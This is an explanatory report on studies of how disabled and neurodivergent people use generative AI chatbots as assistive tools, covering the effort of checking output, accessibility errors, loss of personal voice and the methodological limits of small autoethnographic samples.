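# Disabled people's use of generative AI as an assistive tool: what lived-experience studies report

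## Chatbots as assistive tools, and how researchers study them

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or speech in response to a request. A chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a general-purpose generative AI system that people use through conversation. Companies offer chatbots to everybody for almost any task, and many disabled people use them for tasks that an impairment or a badly designed setting makes hard.

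*An Autoethnographic Case Study of Generative Artificial Intelligence's Utility for Accessibility* (Glazko, Yamagami and colleagues, 2023) describes "Mia", whose chronic illness causes periods of brain fog, when attention and memory become unreliable. Mia has no good way to skim research papers, so they ask ChatPDF, a service that answers questions about a document, to summarize one. Its answers are occasionally exactly right but often completely wrong. One summary turns a careful argument into advice to consult caregivers instead of chronically ill people themselves. Later that day, as the brain fog gets worse, Mia asks GPT-4 and Bing to make formatted references from web pages. The references also contain mistakes, which Mia doesn't mind this time.

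The reason is that Mia can check a reference field by field, which takes less effort than composing one. To check a summary, Mia would have to read the paper, which the fog prevents. Researchers call this checking verification, and a chatbot's usefulness as an assistive tool depends a good deal on who can do it and how much effort it takes them.

### What makes a chatbot assistive

The World Health Organization (WHO), in its fact sheet *Assistive technology* (2024), describes assistive products as those that help maintain or improve a person's functioning in cognition, communication, hearing, mobility, self-care or vision. Its examples include wheelchairs, hearing aids, and captioning and time-management software. WHO and UNICEF, in *Almost one billion children and adults with disabilities and older persons* (2022), also count apps that support communication and cognition. Software can therefore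 be an assistive product, but WHO's page *Improving access to Assistive Technology* defines the "primary purpose" of such products as maintaining or improving functioning, which is not ChatGPT's primary purpose.

A definition based on use fits chatbots better. Under this definition, assistive technology is any product a disabled person uses to do something that an impairment or an inaccessible setting makes hard. The same chatbot can therefore be assistive technology for Mia but only a convenience for a colleague.

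The definition includes the setting because of an argument that disability activists began making in the 1960s, known as the "social model". *What Do We Mean by "Accessibility Research"?* (Mack, McDonnell and colleagues, 2021) describes the model as separating impairment, a condition of the body or mind, from disability, which social arrangements produce. For example, a blind person who uses a screen reader (software that speaks the text on a screen) can read a well-made document but not a scanned photograph of the same page. Text that a screen reader can handle is that person's access need, meaning what they require to take part.

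Writers on disability disagree about whether to use person-first language ("people with disabilities"), which names the person before the condition, or identity-first language ("disabled people"), which treats disability as part of who someone is or as something society does to people. WHO prefers person-first wording. Johnson, Lewis and colleagues (2026) write "disabled people" in *I Don't Trust it, but I Use it*, and Glazko and colleagues use both forms in one paper. This report uses identity-first language.

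Most assistive devices are designed for one kind of impairment, and many people cannot get them. According to WHO, as few as 3% of people in some low-income countries have the assistive products they need, compared with 90% in some high-income countries, and the barriers include high cost and a shortage of trained staff. A chatbot needs no prescription, fitting or proof of diagnosis. Anyone with an internet connection can usually try one free, although free accounts have limits that a person who depends on the tool may soon reach. Users may also not notice when a chatbot fails, as they would with a hearing aid's flat battery, because its wrong answers are as fluent as its right ones.

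### Three kinds of need

The uses that disabled people describe fall mostly under cognitive load, communication and information work.

Cognitive load is the mental effort a task takes. Much of this effort goes into executive function, the mental work of planning, starting, ordering and finishing tasks. Psychologists often divide executive function into holding back impulses, keeping information in mind while working on it, and switching between ideas, as in *Associations Between Second-Language Proficiency and Executive Functions in Autistic and Neurotypical Children*. A person can know how to write a report and still be unable to begin it. Difficulties like this are common among neurodivergent people, whose minds work differently from the social norm, as with autism, ADHD (attention deficit hyperactivity disorder) or dyslexia. A chatbot can break the report into steps or draft a rough first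 paragraph for the person to react to and revise.

Brain fog is less clearly defined. In *Defining Brain Fog*, Denno and Hampshire (2025) reviewed research on it in conditions as different as COVID, menopause and lupus. They found a common core of trouble with attention, memory and language, which is often variable and overlaps with fatigue. They advise researchers to avoid the term where possible because its meaning is so unclear. In *Subjective brain fog*, a study of 25,796 participants, people with brain fog reported difficulty following conversations and remembering appointments, but scored only about 0.1 standard deviations worse on cognitive tests, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. To learn how brain fog affects a working day, researchers probably have to ask people who have it.

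Chronically ill people often count their energy in "spoons". They have a limited number each day, and tasks such as showering, making a phone call or writing an email use them up. Glazko, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Autoethnographic Insights from Neurodivergent GAI "Power Users"*, connect this with "crip time", the slower or differently timed schedule on which some disabled people work. Having a chatbot draft an email may save a spoon, but it may use one up if the draft needs careful checking.

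The need for help with communication often comes from other people's expectations. Masking means hiding neurodivergent traits to be accepted or to avoid harm, for instance by rewording a blunt message until it sounds warm. Code-switching means changing one's language or manner to fit the dominant norms of a setting, as when a speaker of African American English shifts to standard English at work. A Black autistic employee may have to do both in one meeting. Glazko, Cha and colleagues review research that links both habits to exhaustion, and masking also to loss of identity and higher suicidality. Chatbots are good at this sort of rewording, but it is an open question whether they relieve the pressure to conform or just make conforming quicker. People who cannot rely on speech face a more direct difficulty. They use augmentative and alternative communication (AAC), a range of devices and methods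 that includes typing words for a synthetic voice to speak, and for some of them every keystroke takes effort.

Information work covers reading, summarising, searching and finding out what is in a picture. For example, a blind person may want a photograph described, and a dyslexic person may want a legal letter rewritten in plain language.

These needs overlap across diagnoses. In a review of earlier studies, Johnson and colleagues found that communication support was prominent among deaf, neurodivergent and blind users, and that both deaf and neurodivergent users were concerned about mental fatigue. A single task can also involve several needs. Answering a stern email, for example, takes energy, the right tone and an understanding of the email.

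### How researchers gather the accounts

A lived-experience study draws its evidence from disabled people's own accounts of what they do and what happens to them. It can show why someone started using a chatbot, what they gave up for it and how a mistake affected them, but not how often the chatbot makes mistakes.

In an autoethnography, researchers record and analyse their own experience. The method suits disabled researchers who face obstacles to other kinds of fieldwork, and it picks up small things that an outsider would not think to ask about. Critics find it self-indulgent and lacking in rigour, a criticism that *I Am Human, Just Like You* (2024) addresses. Researchers often respond by working as a group, so that colleagues can question each other's reading of events. Glazko, Yamagami and colleagues (2023) did this. After each member had written up their experiences, a second member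 labelled the themes in the notes. To protect privacy, the team then merged notes into composite characters. "Mia" combines two people, and a reader cannot tell which parts of the day belonged to whom. People writing a paper about a tool also go looking for uses of it, and this team says that they "actively looked for opportunities" to try generative AI.

A diary records events soon after they happen, before memory has altered them, but it omits whatever the diarist thinks isn't worth recording. In the 2025 study, some of the eight authors left out everyday uses that seemed unrelated to accessibility. An interviewer can ask what a person meant, but has to rely on that person's recall. The 2025 team used customised chatbots for both the diaries and the interviews, partly so that members could write anonymously about stigmatised conditions. Members were more candid as a result, but some data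 was lost because the interviewing chatbot asked few follow-up questions and, when one author complained about repetition, skipped 22 of its 54 questions.

Johnson and colleagues ran seven focus groups of two to five people, choosing this format because it lets participants build on each other's stories. They acknowledge that a dominant participant can sway a group and that people may keep sensitive matters to themselves. They also had trouble with scammers, a frequent problem in online recruitment, and discarded a whole group's data if a scammer got into its session.

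Researchers who analyse online posts can reach far more people and read what they wrote when no researcher was present. Carik and colleagues worked from 55,114 posts in neurodivergent communities on Reddit. But researchers can't question the writers or confirm their diagnoses, and people who post about a chatbot are likely to have stronger feelings about it than people who don't.

In a survey, researchers ask everyone the same questions. Of the methods described here, only surveys can estimate how common a practice is, and only if the people who answer resemble those who don't. Fixed lists of answers give people little chance to report uses the researchers didn't anticipate.

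### Who takes part, and what the numbers mean

Small samples are normal in this field. Mack and colleagues examined 506 accessibility papers from 2010 to 2019 at two leading computing conferences and found a median of 13 people in groups of disabled or older participants. For autistic participants, the median was 9. Most studies of chatbots are also small. Johnson and colleagues tabulate ten studies of disabled people's current use of generative AI. Apart from the Reddit analysis, the groups of interviewees or author-participants range from 8 to 33 people, and the larger of two surveys had 80 respondents.

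One blind person who cannot check a chart is enough to show that the problem exists. But a small sample in which nobody reports a problem is much weaker evidence that the problem doesn't occur. If a difficulty affects one user in ten, a random group of 13 has about a one in four chance of including nobody who has met it (0.9¹³ ≈ 0.25).

These studies are even less reliable as a guide to how common an experience is. Three of the 20 people in Johnson and colleagues' focus groups did not use generative AI. Even if those 20 had been chosen at random, the true share of non-users could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 38%, and the researchers sought a varied group rather than a random one. Counts of themes are easier to misread. Researchers labelled 55 passages in the 2025 diaries as "communication", 41 as good experiences and 22 as bad ones. Eight people wrote those passages, some much more than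 others, so the counts don't show what proportion of neurodivergent people are satisfied.

The volunteers are also unusual. All eight authors in 2025 had a college education in computer science, and joining required at least three months of steady use. Eight of the ten focus-group participants who answered questions about their background had at least a bachelor's degree. People who try a chatbot briefly and give up are unlikely to join a study of people who use one, so the accounts probably lean towards success. Johnson and colleagues partly corrected for this by not requiring any prior use.

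Other people are missing from the research for reasons that predate chatbots. Among the papers that Mack and colleagues examined, 43.5% concerned blind people and people with low vision, while 2.8% concerned people with intellectual or developmental disabilities. Recent work on chatbots pays more attention to neurodivergent people than this earlier research did. Of 477 papers with user studies, 47 included no disabled or older participants. In 18 of those 47, specialists or caregivers spoke on their behalf, which is the practice ChatPDF's faulty summary recommended to Mia.

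Jennifer Mankoff of the University of Washington co-wrote both autoethnographies and the focus-group study, so agreement among the three is weaker evidence than agreement among studies by three unconnected teams would be.

### Reading findings about older models

Most of the accounts describe models from 2023 to 2025. The first autoethnography ran from March to June 2023 and covered tools such as GPT-4 and the image generator DALL-E 2. The diaries published in 2025 date from March to July 2024. Models have improved greatly since then, so a garbled summary from the spring of 2023 is poor evidence of how well a chatbot would summarize the same paper today.

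Complaints about chatbots can usefully be sorted by whether a perfect model would end them. Invented references and misread documents would mostly disappear, but other problems would remain. An unemployed user may still be unable to afford the chatbot. Users would still give a company details of their health, and a memory feature, which carries information from one conversation into later ones, may keep using those details for months. Colleagues may still sneer at a person who needs the help. Several of these burdens are known as an accessibility tax, meaning the extra money, time, effort or disclosure that a technology requires of disabled people.

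Verification falls somewhere in between. Suppose the share of wrong summaries drops from one in five to one in a hundred. Mia is far better off, but still can't tell which summary is wrong and by then will probably have stopped checking. That may be acceptable for skimming papers, but it may not be for reading the dose on a medicine label.

Ableism means treating disabled people as lesser, or treating a non-disabled body and mind as the default. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) collects earlier findings of ableism in language models, including a link between disability and negative sentiment and a penalty for disability-related credentials in résumé screening. Those results also come from earlier models, and newer ones may do better. Glazko, Yamagami and colleagues hoped that general progress would fix many of the errors they met, but they listed ableist output, poor training data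 and the lack of accessible ways to check output among the problems that somebody would have to work on deliberately. They included ableism partly because an ableist mistake tends to match what people already believe, so a human checker may miss it.

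## The first autoethnography: seven researchers, three months in 2023

Mia is one of seven characters in the 2023 autoethnography. The characters are based on seven accessibility researchers, from junior PhD students to senior faculty. Some of the researchers identify as blind, hard of hearing, neurodiverse or chronically ill, and some don't identify as disabled. Between them, they already used screen magnifiers, automated captions, reminder apps, a cane and noise-cancelling headphones, and a few had been using AI-powered access tools for six months or more.

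Throughout the three months, Glazko and colleagues each noted in a shared document why they had used generative AI, what went well and badly, whether it met the access need, and whether the output raised any issue of ableism or representation. They also met weekly to compare experiences. A colleague later labelled each person's notes for the need involved, the tool's value in meeting it, its ability to produce accessible material, and any concerns. The team then went over the themes together.

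Two of the researchers turned the notes into vignettes, short stories that quote directly from them. Mia, Ally, Kaia and Ruby each combine two people's experiences, while Sam, Jay and Jun each draw on one person's. That makes eleven contributions from a team of seven, so some people must appear more than once, and the seven stories are not independent. The vignettes also give no counts. Mia reports that ChatPDF was "often" wrong, but not how many questions they asked it. Meta and Google were among the funders, though the vignettes do not read as promotion for generative AI.

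### Four people's own access needs

Mia already knew the paper well, unlike most people who ask for a summary, and so caught the error in the summary that recommended consulting caregivers. In a University of Washington (2023) news release, Jennifer Mankoff, who contributed to Mia's account, called such subtle errors some of the "most insidious", since they can easily go unnoticed. The mistakes in the references were easier to spot, such as a web page labelled as a journal article. Mankoff described the benefit of using AI for references as switching from a "generation" task to a "verification" task. Mia never used a chatbot to draft the paper they were writing. They write quickly, and correcting the output until it sounded like them took longer than writing it themselves.

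Later models still make mistakes in references. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, all with web search, for references to 931 papers. The models got 83.6% of the fields right, but only 50.9% of the references were right in every field. They invented 1.8% of fields and left out about 10%. Mia was citing web pages, not published papers, so these rates may not apply, but users still have to check each field.

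Summaries are harder to score. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Even when the prompt asked for accuracy, most of the models overstated the findings, three of them in 26–73% of cases, and newer models tended to do worse than older ones. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, and the rates may well have fallen, but a person who hasn't read the paper still has little reason to suspect a slightly overbroad conclusion, because it reads well.

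Sam is autistic and anxious about casual written messages. After some misunderstandings on Slack, a workplace messaging service, Sam spent a long time deciding whether to send each message. A lecturer had described ChatGPT as good at sounding confident, so Sam asked GPT-4 to make the messages confident and concise, and felt "immense relief" at the results. Unsure whether the messages were better, Sam ran both versions through Grammarly, a writing checker, which scored the new ones as clearer and more engaging. Sam then asked trusted peers for their honest opinion of both versions. They often preferred the originals and called the new messages "robotic".

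Sam still preferred the rewritten ones. Sam compared the process to "rubber ducking", programmers' habit of explaining a problem aloud to a toy duck, and said it gave them more confidence than writing alone. Sam wasn't obviously wrong, since the peers compared two versions side by side, whereas a colleague would receive only one, and part of the aim was to stop agonising and press send. Glazko and colleagues conclude that the writer's opinion, the reader's opinion and the automatic scores all matter, and that the weight given to each should depend on the occasion.

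Sam also used ChatGPT to translate a holiday greeting for relatives overseas. Google Translate usually produced stiff text with sayings translated word for word, and Sam didn't always have the energy to fix it. ChatGPT's version was friendlier and used conventional sayings. Sam writes the language badly but understands it fairly well, so they could judge the translation themselves.

Ally has aphantasia, meaning she cannot form mental images, and she tends to skip descriptions of scenery in novels. She pasted a passage about a character's childhood home into two image generators. DALL-E 2 caught some of the atmosphere, and Midjourney did much better. She also has a motor impairment that makes drawing slow, and she was "thrilled" with Midjourney's pictures of a craft idea, a crocheted lavender husky in ski goggles.

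Ally then needed an illustration of happy disabled people for a proposal. Midjourney's images showed few kinds of disability and got the assistive devices wrong. They kept placing the people at a party, even when the prompt ruled parties out, and one included a detached hand resting on a detached prosthetic leg. She ended up with nothing she could use. Ableism may not explain all of this. Ally had a particular picture in mind, and anyone who does may need many attempts to get it. Searching for a photograph might have been quicker.

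More recent evidence suggests that bias was a large part of the problem. Lichtenberg, Gatt and Masthoff (2026), in *Beyond wheelchairs and blindfolds*, generated 119,680 images with 17 models. All the models mostly depicted a "disabled" person as a wheelchair user, and these images varied less than those of people with no stated impairment. Older white women appeared about 11 times as often for "disabled" prompts as for prompts that mentioned no impairment. Other AI models labelled the images, and no disabled people judged them, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

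Jay, an experienced software developer who is legally blind and uses a screen reader, wanted to build his own stock-trading app. He asked GPT-4 to describe the icons, layout and colours of Apple's Stocks app. He found the answer very helpful, though possibly out of date, and could compare some of it with what sighted people had told him. GPT-4 then wrote starter code for a similar layout. Jay knew the programming language well enough to think the code looked right, but unlike Ally, who could see that her pictures were wrong, he had no way to tell whether the layout looked right on screen.

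Jay's second task was to chart the results of a topic model, a program that groups the words in a collection of texts into topics. He had run it under many different settings and wanted to compare the results. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, suggested plotting code. Jay took some suggestions as they came, had Copilot produce ten alternatives at a time, and looked up the functions they used. He was glad to have a starting point, but a colleague who saw the finished chart told him it made no sense.

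### False promises about accessibility rules

The other three vignettes are about making material accessible to other people, and in these the team did not disclose whether the person doing the work was disabled.

Kaia was preparing a table for a research paper and needed it to work with screen readers. GPT-4 gave her accurate steps, including finishing the job in a separate program, and produced a plain table with a line around every cell. These lines make a table easier to tag correctly for a screen reader, but GPT-4 removed them when she asked for something more attractive. When she asked it to put thin lines back, it used a command that doesn't exist.

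Jun was preparing slides for his first class as an instructor. He learned from GPT-4's general tips to attach text descriptions to buttons and links. But when he had GPT-4 open the slides online and assess them, it told him to caption his videos, though he had none. He then pasted in the underlying code, and GPT-4 found real faults, including poor colour contrast. It still missed several others, including buttons without the text descriptions it had recommended.

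Ruby, a computer science student, asked GPT-4 for an accessible chart of fruit consumption and got one with inaccessible colours. They then asked for colours suited to people with colour vision deficiency, and GPT-4 used mostly yellow, amber and green. Ruby ran both charts through an online colour blindness simulator, and the second looked worse than the first.

Glazko and colleagues call these "false promises". The chatbot could state the rules and confidently claimed to know them, but its solution broke them. Ruby suspected a problem with the colours and knew where to test them. Someone with less experience might have published the chart believing it was accessible, leaving a disabled reader to discover that it wasn't.

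Models have changed a great deal since then, but this failure has persisted more than most. Microsoft's *A11y LLM Eval report* ("a11y" is shorthand for accessibility) gives results for eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, whose web pages and page components were put through automated checks. When the prompt didn't mention accessibility, 12% of the samples passed every check. With a minimal instruction, roughly what Ruby asked for, 37% passed. *AI-generated accessibility, an update*, by Fairchild, gives that instruction as "All output MUST be accessible". Basic written guidance raised the rate to 60%, and having the model follow expert guidance and then review its work against a checklist raised it to 86%.

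The models were the same in every condition, so they could clearly produce better code than they did by default. However, the pass rates overstate how accessible the code was, because automated checks detect only some accessibility problems. Fairchild recommends continued testing by people, including disabled people. The most common failure in the automated checks was low contrast between text and background. This fault is different from Ruby's, but software can measure it exactly. *AIMAC*, a benchmark from the GAAD Foundation, a digital accessibility charity, gave a similar result in January 2026. None of the 37 models it tested had a typical score free of violations, and low contrast made up 82.8% of the violations. Mankoff and Venkatesh Potluri, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, advised on the benchmark.

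Both the 2023 team and Fairchild suspect the training data is the cause. Most web pages are inaccessible, and charts with well-chosen colours are rarely labelled as such. As a modest remedy, *When Disability Disclosure Travels* proposes that chatbots cite a source for claims about accessibility or mark them as unverified.

### The effort of checking, as a sum

The main finding of the 2023 study is that generative AI helped most when its output was easy to check or when little depended on it. It helped least when checking required the same ability, or the same kind of help, that the person was using the tool to replace. This can be written as a comparison of effort. A tool saves effort when

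prompting + checking + repairing < doing the task unaided.

If the only way to check a result is to do the whole task, the tool can't save effort, because checking takes as much effort as working unaided and prompting adds more. Mia's summaries come close to this. Brain fog doesn't make the tool more worthwhile for them, because it makes both checking and working unaided harder. However, it adds far more effort to composing references than to checking them.

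The figures below are invented, and one unit is roughly a minute of clear-headed work.

| Invented units of effort | Mia: one reference, in brain fog | Jay: chart right first time | Jay: one failed chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Prompting | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Checking | 3 | 55 | 80 |
| Repairing | 1 | 0 | 15 |
| Total with the tool | 5 | 65 | 105 |

In Mia's column, half of the references need a repair that takes 2 units of effort, an average of 1 per reference. The tool halves the effort. On a clear day, the work might take 4 units without the tool and 3.5 with it, so Mia might not bother using it.

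Without Copilot, Jay spends 75 units writing the code and 25 finding a sighted colleague, waiting, and having the chart described. With Copilot, he still needs the colleague, so checking takes those 25 units plus 30 for reading suggestions and looking up functions. If the first chart is right, he saves 35 units. If it's wrong, he spends 15 more on repairs and 25 on having the chart described again, which leaves him worse off than if he hadn't used Copilot.

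For a sighted developer, the figures would be the same except that looking at the chart would take 1 unit. The work would then take 76 units unaided and 41 with Copilot, so this developer would also save 35 if all went well. But each failed chart would add only 16 units, so the developer could have two failures and still use fewer units than without Copilot. Copilot's error rate is the same for both people. Programmers normally make a chart by generating it, looking at it and adjusting the code, and Jay has to ask someone to look at the chart in every round. Other kinds of checking can be slow as well. Blind participants in *Finding the Signal in the Noise* (2026) had to test a chatbot's technical instructions step by step with a screen reader.

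*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this choice for workplaces, without reference to disability. A worker can do a task by hand, give it to an AI and check the result, or give it to an AI without checking. Checking takes effort, and the worker has to redo the task if they find an error. In this model, the best choice is generally to hand over everything or nothing, and a very small difference in the worker's ability to spot errors can change which is better. If the same holds for Mia, slightly worse brain fog one afternoon could change the sensible choice, even with the same tool.

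The comparison leaves out the harm done by an uncaught error, which depends on the stakes. Ally lost nothing if Midjourney gave the house in her novel the wrong roof, but a meaningless chart in a published paper could do harm. The comparison also leaves out benefits other than saved effort, such as Sam's relief. And it applies only if the person could do the task unaided, whereas the team found that existing tools without generative AI could not meet many of their needs. Ally cannot picture a scene in her head however hard she tries, so even a mediocre image helps her.

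### What better models do and don't fix

Companies have since replaced the models in the vignettes, so the error rates are out of date. The team also had to work out which tool suited each task and how to phrase each request, and a newer model probably needs less careful prompting. In the comparison above, better models reduce the effort of prompting and the need for repairs, but Jay still can't see the chart. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026), about blind and low-vision people who design 3D objects, still cites the 2023 study for the point that the source, the output or the means of checking is often inaccessible.

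Better models may make the remaining errors harder to deal with. *Playing telephone with generative models* (Elavsky and Bearfield, 2025) uses the term "verification disability", with "disability" in the social model's sense, for a situation in which a system gives people no adequate way to check its output. The result is "compelled reliance", where a person has no reasonable alternative to trusting the output. If a model is usually right, someone who always trusts it will do better than someone who never does, so trust is the sensible policy even though it lets the occasional serious error through.

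The 2023 team suggested some ways to make checking accessible. A blind person could feel a tactile version of a chart, or have text turned into a picture and back, then compare the two texts. Elavsky and Bearfield tried something similar with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. They had a model describe a bar chart about wage theft, asked a fresh chat to draw a chart from the description, and repeated the process. The original chart gave wage theft as "more than 19", but the "more than" disappeared. By the end, Claude's other four values had drifted from 5.3, 4.1, 3.8 and 0.34 to 5.5, 4.5, 4 and 0.5. When the researchers asked for a description for a blind person, both models cited a source that doesn't exist, the "Economic Policy Foundation".

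This was a demonstration with a single chart, and the researchers were looking for failures. They also discarded the original data at the first step, which Jay wouldn't have to do. His results were in a file that his screen reader could read, so he could have checked a description of the chart against the numbers. That would have revealed a wrong value, though perhaps not a confusing layout.

The team also suggested automatic scores, like the ones Grammarly gave Sam, which are much quicker than inspecting the work. But choosing what to score is difficult. Grammarly's scores matched Sam's opinion of the messages, but the people who might have to read them disagreed.

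## Neurodivergent researchers' diaries of daily use

The 2023 team spent three months looking for tasks that generative AI might help with. Two years later, Glazko and colleagues published a second autoethnography, about people who already relied on generative AI. All eight authors identify as neurodivergent, and their conditions include ADHD, autism, obsessive-compulsive disorder, bipolar disorder, anxiety and migraines. The paper calls them "power users", though their use varied a lot. One spent 5 to 10 minutes with ChatGPT on a normal day, and another about five hours.

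Each author kept a diary for one month between March and July 2024 and then gave an interview about their use over a longer period. The team collected 67 reflections and wrote nine vignettes, each merging three to seven reflections, so a character such as Mia may represent several people. GitHub and Microsoft, which sell the coding assistant Copilot, helped fund the work.

### Anonymous diaries, written to a chatbot

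The researchers wanted to write about mental health, legal trouble and arguments with other people, and didn't necessarily want their co-authors to know who had written what. So they typed their entries into DiaryGPT, a customised version of ChatGPT that asked scripted questions, and submitted them anonymously. One researcher, asked where they would be comfortable disclosing their use of generative AI, replied, "Not at all comfortable! Thus, the anonymity". Some universities also require staff to report certain disclosures, which was another reason for anonymity.

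The anonymity protected the researchers only from their colleagues. Their entries still went to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and one author worried that somebody might break in and extract the conversations.

The chatbots worked poorly as research tools. The team instructed the first version of DiaryGPT to follow good practice for diary studies. After several days, one author compared it to "a horribly bad therapist" and called it "saccharine sweet". The team rewrote the instructions, and most members switched to the plainer version. Four of the eight authors had problems in their interviews with InterviewGPT. One author's complaint made it skip 22 questions. Another returned from a break to find that it had condensed 20 of the 54 questions into two. A third lost half an interview to a fault in the voice mode and had to start again. The fourth asked for a list of the remaining questions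 and answered only some of them.

The team let everyone add to their answers later, but the gaps still affect how to read the results. For example, the paper reports that three authors worried about becoming too dependent on generative AI. The other five may not have been worried, or the chatbot's questions may never have prompted them to mention it.

### Why they started and why they continued

One author first tried generative AI because they liked new technology and were curious. Another had seen a TikTok video about ChatGPT and "instantly went to try it", and a third liked the idea of making art by typing. None of the reasons the paper quotes for starting is about disability. Every author had started by the spring of 2023.

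Access needs were among the researchers' reasons for continuing to use generative AI. An author with ADHD said that it kept them on track and kept up their momentum. Another described their mental energy as "randomly there, or not there", and could now get things done on days when they had none. A third needed summaries more when their health got worse, and loved being able to ask questions without worrying what people would think.

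Most of the authors had used generative AI for well over a year, whereas many people give up an assistive device within the first year. But the study's entry rule had excluded anyone who quickly dropped chatbots.

### Why the counts are not success rates

To analyse the diaries, the researchers split them into passages of a few sentences and labelled each one by topic. They started with 637 labels and merged them into 107. The most common uses were communication (55), writing (51) and information (46), followed by learning (34) and coding (29). They labelled their own experiences "good" 41 times, "bad" 22 times and "mixed" 14 times.

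These last figures don't give a meaningful success rate, whether 41 is divided by the 77 experience labels (53%) or by the 67 reflections (61%). Some authors wrote far more than others, and a single reflection can carry several labels, which is why there are more labels than reflections. Nobody counted the attempts, either. The authors averaged about eight reflections each in a month, and some of them used generative AI for hours a day, so most of their use went unrecorded. They probably wrote about striking occasions more often than dull ones.

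The labels for faults are even harder to interpret. "Inauthentic voice" appears 14 times and "error in output" only 6 times. Errors may be undercounted, because a writer notices a false tone straight away but can record an error only if somebody catches it, and several authors admitted that they didn't always check. The wrong tone may also have been the bigger nuisance.

### Saving time and energy

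Max, a junior research engineer with ADHD and migraines, has a daily check-in with a team lead. The day after a migraine, Max has to learn a difficult software concept before the meeting but finds large blocks of text uncomfortable to read. ChatGPT gives an explanation suited to Max's needs, so Max doesn't have to read the Wikipedia article. The team lead is pleased and assigns Max a new project, an app for Apple's Vision Pro headset. This time ChatGPT and Gemini both produce code full of errors, most of which Max doesn't know how to fix.

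All eight authors used generative AI to save time or stay on schedule at work, and three described using it to conserve mental energy. It helps most on bad days, when checking its output is also hardest, so it is tempting not to check. One author usually checked but had sometimes risked not doing so, knowing that "I could make myself look like a clown" by passing on something false. The same author said, "Sometimes, I don't really choose to use it", and described being tired and slow, with a class starting in 20 minutes and a paper they needed to understand.

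Rachel, an experienced technologist, has an easier time. She uses generative AI for dull, draining jobs, such as formatting references and writing repetitive code, and does critical work herself. When Copilot suggests poor code, she starts typing the right solution until its suggestions follow hers. She always checks the output, and she finds that generative AI saves her energy overall even though she constantly corrects it. Unlike Max, she has the expertise to check output easily, and nobody is waiting for an answer she doesn't have. Glazko and colleagues blame deadlines and a fast working culture, rather than ignorance, for the risks that people like Max take.

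Max also worries about learning less. They have relied on generative AI for so long that they sometimes feel unable to succeed without it, and they now think personal growth is "100x more valuable than finishing this ticket one day earlier". Another author believed that overdependence weakens the part of the brain that gathers and interprets information. Nobody measured anyone's skills to test these worries. The 34 labels for learning suggest that the authors also used chatbots to study.

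Still, the headset project supports Max's worry. Max normally learns through generative AI, so when it failed they weren't sure what to do next. A current model would probably write much better code for the app, so Max would finish on time but might not notice how little they could do alone. One author liked the errors because they forced a check every time. This author said a tool that was always right would be "less of a tool and more of a substitution".

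### Losing one's own voice

Isaiah, who is neurodivergent and has social anxiety, grew up in a multilingual household and speaks English as a second language. They want to work with a professor they don't yet know, but they keep putting off the email because of anxiety, so they ask GPT to check the wording and make the tone professional. They trust it to do this because its training data is full of what universities treat as standard and appropriate English. GPT's version has none of their personality, and they have to revise it many times to get "a proper mix of me and professionalness".

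Later that day, Isaiah uses generative AI for a text message to a friend they haven't spoken to in a while. The chatbot's familiarity with standard English, which made it useful for the first message, spoils this one, and Isaiah dislikes the result because "it does not preserve my identity".

The chatbot's help doesn't always go unnoticed. One author's friends sometimes noticed that a message didn't sound like its sender. Another said that people teased them about using generative AI or judged it unethical, although they had turned to the chatbot partly to get on better with people. Sam had a similar experience in 2023, when peers called the rewritten messages "robotic", but Sam had asked for their opinion.

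### Chatbots in place of friends and mentors

Alex is a student with a severe anxiety disorder. People have told him that he is annoying, and he has stopped asking others for help. When a harsh review of his paper upsets him, he takes it to GPT so as not to "dump" his negative emotions on anyone. Late that evening, when his anxiety has eased and his adviser is unavailable, he gets good advice from GPT on writing a polite reply to the reviewers.

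Alex would trust reassurance from a peer or an adviser more than the chatbot's. He knows he is giving up a chance to build closer relationships and wishes he could talk these things over with his peers, but he is too afraid of being a burden. His friends might not mind. Using the chatbot gets him through the evening, but it doesn't help him find out whether they would.

Another character, Raine, has people to talk to but prefers the chatbot. Raine works in academia, where reporting duties make it hard to discuss low periods with friends or advisers, and search engines respond as if anyone asking about them needs help. Raine insists that they don't need help, and says that "GPT just let me vent in peace". This is a real freedom for somebody who judges their own state correctly, but somebody who misjudged it would probably write a similar diary entry, so Raine's account can't show whether they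 are right.

The authors disagreed about how AI compared with a human mentor. One saved "dumb questions" for ChatGPT to avoid bothering senior colleagues, and thought that, used properly, it had more knowledge than any human mentor. Another felt less anxious knowing that AI reassurance was always available, but found it much less helpful than a mentor's. Glazko and colleagues suggest that the two may have disagreed simply because they had different access to good mentors. The authors mostly found AI's emotional support helpful. In *Neurodivergent Students' Perceptions of AI*, 21 undergraduates likewise said that AI helped them regulate their emotions and feel more confident. Both studies rely on self-reports, which may miss a loss of contact with friends because people can be slow to notice it.

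### Understanding documents

Liam, who has ADHD, receives a legal notice and can't sit through the jargon. ChatGPT's summary is "a godsend", and he can ask about whatever he still doesn't understand. But when finalising his response, he doesn't trust ChatGPT's answer enough to take it at face value, so he phones a lawyer.

Liam then helps a friend find out what "reasonable accommodations" (adjustments for a disabled person) mean in different settings, but he doesn't know what to search for, so he asks ChatGPT. Only one of its three possible answers is useful, but that one contains a phrase he uses in his next question. This leads him to a relevant legal case, and he ends up with two links to supporting information. The mostly wrong reply is good enough because Liam needs a search term and can follow it to a source.

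Conversing with a chatbot can itself be hard for people with attention difficulties. One author with ADHD often gave up on a task if it took too much rephrasing and feedback. Another found that wrong or irrelevant information sent them into unrelated research, and they lost interest in the original work. A third always asked for short answers but reported that "GPT just loves essays". An extra paragraph that would only slightly annoy most readers could make these authors stop. Newer models may well keep to a requested length better, which would help with this complaint more than with most of the others.

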